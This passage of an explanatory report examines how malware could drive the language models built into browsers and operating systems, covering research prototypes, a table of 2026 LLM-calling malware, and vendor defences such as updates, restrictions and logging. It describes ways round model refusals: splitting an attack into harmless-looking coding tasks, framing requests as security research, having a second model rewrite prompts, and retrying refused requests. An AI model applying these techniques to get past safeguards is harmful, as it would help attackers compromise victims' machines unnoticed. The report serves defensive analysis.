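Ordinary computers may still be too weak to run the model, since Dreadnode's developer ran the prototype on a gaming desktop. A missing model is less of an obstacle, because malware could probably make Chrome download it. Lucas was able to get past the check that precedes the download. The download of several gigabytes would come from Google and look like normal browser activity, but the computer must meet Chrome's requirements, and a user might notice the loss of disk space.

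Attackers can't choose which model is on a victim's machine. Oesch and colleagues list several ways around this: malware could carry jailbreaks for many models, use a general jailbreak that works less often, fall back on ordinary malicious code, or attack only machines known to have a particular model. Built-in models make the last option easier because they vary little between machines, although Chrome and the newest macOS each come with more than one model.

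Small models also need a lot of help. Dreadnode's developer wrote special tools so that Phi-3-mini could navigate Windows, then used Claude Code, a far more capable commercial system, to improve the instructions. The Oak Ridge program checked the syntax of everything Gemma wrote before using it. Raz and colleagues had their model review the result of each coding task and send back corrections if the task had failed.

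In all three prototypes, people had planned the attack and the model filled in the steps. A built-in model may therefore help a skilled attacker avoid detection more than it helps a beginner carry out an attack. A beginner could still use malware that someone else had written.

Slow answers are less of a problem. An attack that took 40 requests would last 5 to 20 minutes if each answer took 7 to 30 seconds, as in the April test of Apple's model. A person would find that tedious, but malware can run overnight. The short context is harder to work around, because 4,096 tokens must hold the instructions, the relevant results of earlier steps and the new answer.

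### Attacks in 2026

A brief search of news coverage found no confirmed attack in 2026 that used a vendor's built-in model. In June, Fishbein listed five kinds of malware that call a language model while they run, including PromptLock.

| Malware | What it does | Model | Where the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Creates ransomware or gives an attacker remote control | GPT-4 | OpenAI's servers |
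| LameHug | Explores a machine and steals data | Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B | Hugging Face's servers |
| PromptLock | Steals and encrypts files | gpt-oss-20b | The infected machine or another server |
| PromptFlux | Installs other malware and rewrites its own code | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google's servers |
| QuietVault | Steals software developers' login tokens | Whichever AI tool the victim has | Depends on the tool |

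The QuietVault malware comes closest to using a built-in model. After stealing login tokens, it uses an AI tool already on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. But these tools are command-line assistants that developers install themselves, and many send their requests to a company's servers. In those cases, the attacker is using the victim's account rather than a model that came with the computer.

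Press reports can make a cloud model sound like a built-in one. PromptSpy, Android malware that ESET described in February 2026, sends descriptions of the screen to Gemini and follows its instructions for tapping and swiping, so that the victim can't easily close the malicious app. Computer Weekly's *PromptSpy Android malware may exploit Gemini AI* called this the "onboard" Gemini service, but TechRadar's *PromptSpy malware uses AI tools and Gemini to hijack Android devices* reports that the malware gets API keys from its operators' server. It would need these keys to use Gemini in Google's data centres, but not to use Gemini Nano on the phone.

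PromptSpy may not have been used in a real attack either. According to Help Net Security's *PromptSpy* (2026), ESET had not seen it on its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept. *New Android malware can deploy AI to automate device control* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) describes malware that uses AI as its "eyes" and "hands", but this could be a cloud model just as well as a built-in one.

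The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because this kind of attack avoids the network traffic that might give it away. It could still leave other evidence, such as the fixed prompts in the code of PromptLock and PromptSpy, which researchers could read once they had a sample. If criminals were using built-in models widely, someone would probably have found malware containing such prompts by now. But a few careful attacks on selected targets could easily have gone unnoticed.

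### Why refusals still matter

Malware that calls the installed copy has to get past both the model's refusals and any filter around it, so CyCraft's test of Apple's model and guardrail together is more informative here than for an extracted copy. CyCraft's most successful method used a second model to rewrite the requests repeatedly, and malware on a victim's laptop would normally not have one.

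The two prototypes that had to deal with refusals show which requests get refused. Gemma refused when Oesch and colleagues openly asked for code to exploit a well-known security flaw, but complied when they described the request as security research. The researchers don't report whether the code worked. They mostly avoided refusals by dividing the attack into small programming tasks, such as creating a service that starts with the computer. Gemma wrote the code for these without refusing. It kept no memory between requests, so it could not detect that together they formed an attack.

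Raz and colleagues divided their tasks in the same way and used no special jailbreaks. Their models still refused occasionally, mainly when the task involved stealing or destroying files.

Refusal training therefore protects best against obviously malicious requests. A vendor could make a model more cautious about deleting files or reading passwords, but people have good reasons to ask for both. This trade-off is worst for the kind of work Lucas tested, because sorting through someone's email is a normal use of a built-in model.

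Even occasional refusals can stop malware that runs unattended. Suppose an attack needs ten answers and the model refuses each request 10% of the time. The chance that it answers all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the malware can retry each refused request once, and the retry also has a 10% chance of being refused, the chance of getting all ten answers rises to about 90%.

Repeated attempts are risky on a commercial service. Raz and colleagues avoided such services partly because the provider could suspend their account for requests related to ransomware. On the victim's own machine, nobody monitors the requests, so the malware can keep trying. Refusals would protect much better if software on the machine also counted them.

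### What a vendor can still control

**Updates** are the clearest form of control that a vendor keeps over an installed model but loses over an extracted copy. Google makes some updates to stop known jailbreaks, but even a routine update might break malware with instructions tuned to the previous version. Google could also withdraw the model entirely.

**Restrictions** work better on some systems than others. Android's quotas would slow down an app that sent hundreds of requests, and its rule about foreground use would make those requests hard to hide. Chrome could ask users for permission before a website runs the model, but this would do less against desktop malware, which can imitate the user's clicks, as Lucas did. The operating system could provide a stronger check by identifying which program is calling the model and refusing unknown ones, but this would also block harmless wrappers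 unless their users could approve them.

Owners can protect themselves by removing the model, which Chrome now allows, or by switching off Apple Intelligence. Oesch and colleagues suggest a less drastic option, letting users turn off code generation if they don't need it. This would have stopped their prototype, but probably not the sorting of emails and images. They also recommend limiting a model to the tools it needs.

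**Logging** is the most difficult of the three. Oesch and colleagues want systems to record every prompt and answer, with the user and time, and to raise an alert when someone makes an unusual number of code requests. Security companies could then share rules for recognising abuse, as they already do for network attacks. But vendors advertise that nobody else sees what people type into these models, so the records would have to stay on the device or go to the employer that owns it. A full log would also collect private messages in one place, where an intruder could steal them.

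A vendor could instead record only which program called the model, when and how often it did so, and how many times the model refused. These records would reveal much less about the user but would still show, for example, an unfamiliar program sending hundreds of requests at three in the morning.

If vendors completely closed off the built-in model, attackers could still bring their own small open-weight model, but defenders could look for the large download and the unfamiliar software needed to run it.
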